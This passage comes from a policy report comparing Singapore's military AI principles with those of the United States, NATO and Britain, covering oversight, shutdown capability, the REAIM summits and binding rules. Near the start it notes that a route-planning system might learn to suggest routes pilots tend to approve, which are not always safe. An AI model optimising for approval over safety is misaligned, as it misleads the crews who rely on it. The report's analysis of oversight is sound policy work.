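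The air force had used the system on only five flights and had changed it between them. Even if the system had stayed the same and all five flights had gone perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The developers next want the system to learn from the routes that crews accept, alter or reject. This could make it more useful, but it may learn to suggest routes that pilots tend to approve, which aren't always safe, and its reasoning may become harder to follow.

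A second tool at the exercise, an app for coordinating air strikes, cut the time needed to call one by 50% to 80%. The app sends coordinates digitally. Pilots and ground troops used to read them aloud over poor connections and sometimes got them wrong, so the app should prevent some dangerous mistakes, but the published figures measure only the time saved.

### Whether outsiders can check

Nobody outside the government and its partners can currently verify whether the SAF's AI systems comply with the principles. MINDEF has not published a list of the systems it has assessed or an example of one that failed. Engineers are known to test the systems, but they would have good reason to do so even without the principles, because soldiers need reliable equipment.

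The government answers that secrecy helps to deter attack. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, told parliament in February that the SAF, like other professional armed forces, do "not disclose every capability we develop or deploy", and that they announce acquisitions when doing so is operationally useful. In July Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing at IGNITE Innovation Symposium*, urged his staff always to keep something in reserve that will surprise adversaries.

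MINDEF has good reason to withhold some test results. If it revealed that a detector often misses small plastic drones flying below 50 metres, an enemy would know what to build and how to fly it. Singapore has more to lose from this than most countries because it is small and has no room to retreat.

Security is a much weaker reason to withhold procedures, because an enemy gains almost nothing from learning which office approves an AI system, whether that office is independent of the developers, or how many systems it sent back last year. Britain already publishes reports on how it implements its own principles. MINDEF could also show the sensitive results to auditors or members of parliament with security clearance. It has already let foreign experts review its testing methods for the patrol boats, but it does not seem to have said whether anyone independent has reviewed the software that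 helps to choose targets.

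## How the principles compare with those of other states

The Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI in February 2020, about twenty months before Ng Eng Hen announced Singapore's. NATO published six on 22 October 2021, ten days after his speech, and Britain followed with five in June 2022. None of them is legally binding. Liivoja finds that Singapore's principles use much of the same vocabulary as the others but focus more narrowly and clearly on managing risk.

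The American list came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of technology experts and business leaders that advises the Pentagon. RSIS's *AI Ethical Principles* (2020) summarises the five:

- **Responsible:** people remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department works to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the staff involved have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its use.
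- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test it throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The Pentagon deliberately kept the wording broad. Lieutenant General Shanahan, who had led its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said "the last thing we wanted to do was put handcuffs on the department". His centre had already held several days of exchanges with Singapore's DSTA in 2019 on AI for disaster relief. In 2020 it announced the AI Partnership for Defense, through which like-minded countries share ways of building ethics into AI systems. These contacts may explain why "responsible" and "reliable" are on both lists, though the words are common enough in AI policy that Singapore could have chosen them independently.

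NATO's six principles are close to the American ones. The main addition is a separate principle of lawfulness, which refers to both humanitarian law and human rights law.

Britain's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They concentrate on people and do not include lawfulness, which the surrounding policy covers. The UK Ministry of Defence consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months, according to its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and published the names of its ethics panel, which included a co-founder of the disarmament group Article 36. Singapore consulted for several years but has not named anyone it consulted.

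The British text is more specific than Singapore's about who can refuse a system. Forces may not deploy AI without clear lines of responsibility, and the officer concerned should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved. People can exercise this control by setting a system's limits beforehand instead of approving every shot. For example, the ministry says a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. The ministry still opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".

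### British and American practice by late 2026

Britain reported in October 2025 that seventeen organisations, from the army to the agency that builds submarines, had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence, and some novel or high-risk systems may need a minister's approval. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes these arrangements as "at a formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified people as the greatest difficulty.

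The report shows who is responsible for the process but not whether the AI works. The organisations assessed themselves, the senior officers do not test or certify systems, and the ministry did not name any system that had failed.

In the United States, the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles still formally stand but have lost much of their political support. The best evidence that they still stand is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report describes Responsible AI, in the present tense, as the Pentagon's approach to implementing the principles. The Pentagon reaffirmed them in 2021 and drew up 64 lines of effort in 2022 to put them into practice.

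Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different approach in a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He did not mention the 2020 principles. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. He also listed obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

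That order could eventually affect the principles themselves. "Equitable" seems the most vulnerable, because Hegseth declared in a speech that month that "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Techdatorom's *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences from Military AI Development* (2026). The principle concerns unintended bias, which is partly a matter of accuracy. A program that keeps misidentifying one kind of vehicle is a worse weapon, regardless of one's views on diversity policy.

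The Pentagon's practice had fallen behind its principles before the new strategy. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the GAO report on the blog Bot Mutiny. GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

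These findings look bad for the United States, but they exist only because Congress asked for an audit. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the SAF, so the findings don't show that Singapore follows its principles more closely than the United States follows its own.

### Where the texts differ

The table compares the published principles, drawing mainly on Liivoja's analysis and the British policy. The last row covers what each government has made public about putting its principles into practice.

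| | Singapore | United States | NATO | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility** | Developers and users are responsible for outcomes | Personnel remain responsible for development, deployment and use | Clear human responsibility, to ensure accountability | Clear responsibility from development to decommissioning |
| **Human control** | Not in the four principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Same wording as the United States | Clearly defined means of control throughout the life cycle |
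| **Reliability** | Testing to a level appropriate for the intended use | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the life cycle | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the life cycle | Performance within acceptable limits, with regular retesting |
| **Bias** | Part of "reliable" | Own principle | Own principle | Own principle, together with other harms |
| **Explainability** | Part of "robust"; documentation of development | Own principle, "traceable" | Own principle | Own principle, "understanding"; covers outputs |
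| **Security against attack** | Own principle, "robust" | Part of "reliable" | Part of reliability | Part of reliability |
| **Ability to switch a system off** | Not mentioned | Own principle, "governable" | Own principle | No separate principle |
| **Legality** | Stated outside the principles | No separate principle | Own principle | Stated outside the principles |
| **Published implementation** | Test results for patrol boats; no report on the principles | 2022 plan and 2026 audit | Varies by member state | Policy directive and 2025 report |

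Singapore's decision to treat attacks on AI separately has a good technical basis. Ordinary testing measures how often a system fails on the cases it is likely to encounter, whereas an attacker looks for a case on which it always fails. An image-recognition program could classify 99.9% of ordinary photographs correctly but misidentify every launcher painted with a particular pattern. Testers who treat security as part of reliability may report only the 99.9%. Listing security separately makes this less likely. Liivoja calls Singapore's approach "quite instructive".

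The most serious omission from Singapore's principles is the ability to switch a system off, which the American "governable" principle requires. Singapore's "responsible" principle addresses the same danger, that a system will do something nobody intended, but it relies on defining the use beforehand and holding people responsible afterwards. Neither measure helps operators stop a system while it is acting in an unintended way.

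Stopping a system is also difficult. Suppose a surveillance drone drifts towards an airport's approach path. The operator has to notice, have a working radio link, and have a safe command to send, since cutting the engine over a ferry terminal could kill people. If an enemy jams the link, no command will arrive. Engineers can program the drone to fly home after 30 seconds without contact, but at 20 metres a second it will have flown 600 metres by then. An enemy who discovers the rule could also use a jammer to send a whole fleet home. Engineers therefore have to design the means of stopping a system together with its defences against attack, but Singapore's public text covers only the defences.

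Singapore's public summary does not list governability separately, but its internal rules may still cover it. MINDEF counts the hours its patrol boats have sailed without anyone needing to intervene, which implies that someone can intervene. Britain does not list governability separately either, but it requires enough control to match the risks, which would be hard to achieve with a weapon nobody could stop. If MINDEF has a similar rule, publishing it would be useful, particularly to foreign companies that supply the SAF and need to know what to build.

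Singapore's principles do not mention human control, but this difference from the American and NATO texts matters less than the table suggests. Liivoja doubts that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" clarify the law, and thinks it may be impossible to write more exact wording that suits every AI system. American commanders still have to work out what is "appropriate". The British rule is more useful because it gives a particular officer a reason to refuse.

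Britain also considers how a system will affect people even if it works as designed, which Singapore's principles do not address. Under a policy directive of November 2024, staff must identify everyone an AI system could affect, including the targets of military action, and justify any harm. Liivoja notes that this covers subtler problems than humanitarian law does, such as operators trusting software too readily or losing their skills. For example, a program that reads radar pictures perfectly might satisfy all four of Singapore's principles, yet could leave analysts unable to read the pictures themselves when it breaks down.

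### What Singapore's international endorsements add

Singapore has also supported international texts that cover some of what its own principles leave out. The most important are the outcome documents of the three REAIM summits, a process that the Netherlands and South Korea began. Support for them grew and then fell:

- **Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023:** more than 50 states, including the United States and China.
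- **Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024:** more than 60 states, including the United States but not China.
- **Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026:** 40 states by 26 February, without either power.

These counts come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, includes an undated list of 45 states that endorsed the Pathways, of which only Singapore and the Philippines are in Southeast Asia.

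The United States sponsored a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and about 60 states had endorsed it by November 2024. Singapore appears to have endorsed this declaration and the REAIM Call to Action, although its support for the two later REAIM texts is better documented.

The Political Declaration comes closest to supplying what Singapore's four principles lack, a requirement that systems can be switched off. It says states should have safeguards against failure, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond by disengaging or deactivating a system. If Singapore stands by that measure, it has accepted the substance of "governable". But the declaration is a political promise between governments, and a DSTA engineer working from the four principles would not find the measure in them. The United States,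 which sponsored the declaration, has also since decided that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Singapore helped to shape the REAIM process and endorsed its results. In February 2024 it hosted regional consultations for 15 countries, and Ng co-hosted the Seoul summit that September. He endorsed the Blueprint there because it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint", according to MINDEF's *Dr Ng* (2024), and said it would ensure "appropriate human decision making at crisis points". The Blueprint refers to human judgement and control, which the four principles leave out. As with the American text, however, each government can largely decide for itself what is "appropriate".

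In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on AI that is mostly about cooperation. The ministers wanted to build "collective AI knowledge and capacity" through their existing cyber defence bodies, and encouraged their expert groups to include AI in their work. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, writing for RSIS that August, suggested that joint exercises could lead to a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight, and to advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders. Such notice would be valuable in the Singapore Strait, where a neighbour could easily mistake a patrol drone for a provocation.

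The 2026 Pathways to Action is much more practical. REAIM's participants agreed that decision support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. They also called for:

- legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons
- testing for defined uses, in proportion to the risks
- audit trails and incident reports throughout a system's life
- clear chains of command, so that individuals remain responsible
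- a senior official for responsible AI in the relevant departments

The audit trails and chains of command would considerably narrow the accountability gap. If a drone struck the wrong boat, investigators could find out who had approved the strike and what the software had shown them. Endorsement also gives outsiders questions to put to MINDEF, such as whether it has appointed the official and whether it keeps incident reports.

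But the text only "invites" states to take these steps, "as applicable", and it has no clause on deactivating systems. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS are worried that fewer than half of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed its result. They also note that it includes only two of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, and leaves out a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. Nobody had announced another summit when they wrote, and they think any future one should focus on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing a fourth document.

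### Voluntary principles and binding rules

One argument for voluntary principles is that governments can agree on them. A state that would never sign a treaty limiting its weapons may accept a declaration, and ministers can revise a declaration when the technology changes. Britain argued in 2022 that states would struggle to agree on legal definitions of autonomy, and that new technology could make them redundant or easy to evade. It preferred to build norms about how forces use autonomous weapons. Compliance with a treaty would also be difficult to check, because a software update can remove a drone's need to wait for approval without visibly changing the drone.

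Small states have a further reason for caution. Ng warned in Seoul that all countries will want to use AI to gain an edge over their adversaries. If Singapore committed to slower decisions and a larger neighbour did not, Singapore could lose a battle because of its restraint.

The American experience shows the weakness of relying on voluntary principles. Hegseth changed what "responsible AI" means in the US armed forces with a single memorandum. He also created a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute, which include voluntary principles. The limits on autonomous weapons may change too, since President Trump ordered a new Pentagon directive on them within 90 days of 5 June 2026, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026).

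Some US senators want to put firmer rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft requiring that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or shut them down. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also requires records of how systems select targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses. It would ban using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Binding rules can therefore regulate how armed forces adopt AI without preventing them from doing so.

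The argument that a small state can't safely bind itself is weaker for domestic rules than for treaties. A treaty that only some countries obey could put Singapore at a disadvantage, but a domestic rule requiring a named approver, a record of the decision and a tested way to stop the system would barely hinder it in battle. The rule might even help, because commanders are more likely to use a system they know they can stop. The reasonable course is probably to keep broad principles for international agreements and make the basic procedures binding at home.

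Legal force alone would not be enough. The Pentagon's directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but has never clearly defined those levels. The Senate draft makes a testing office responsible for checking systems under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
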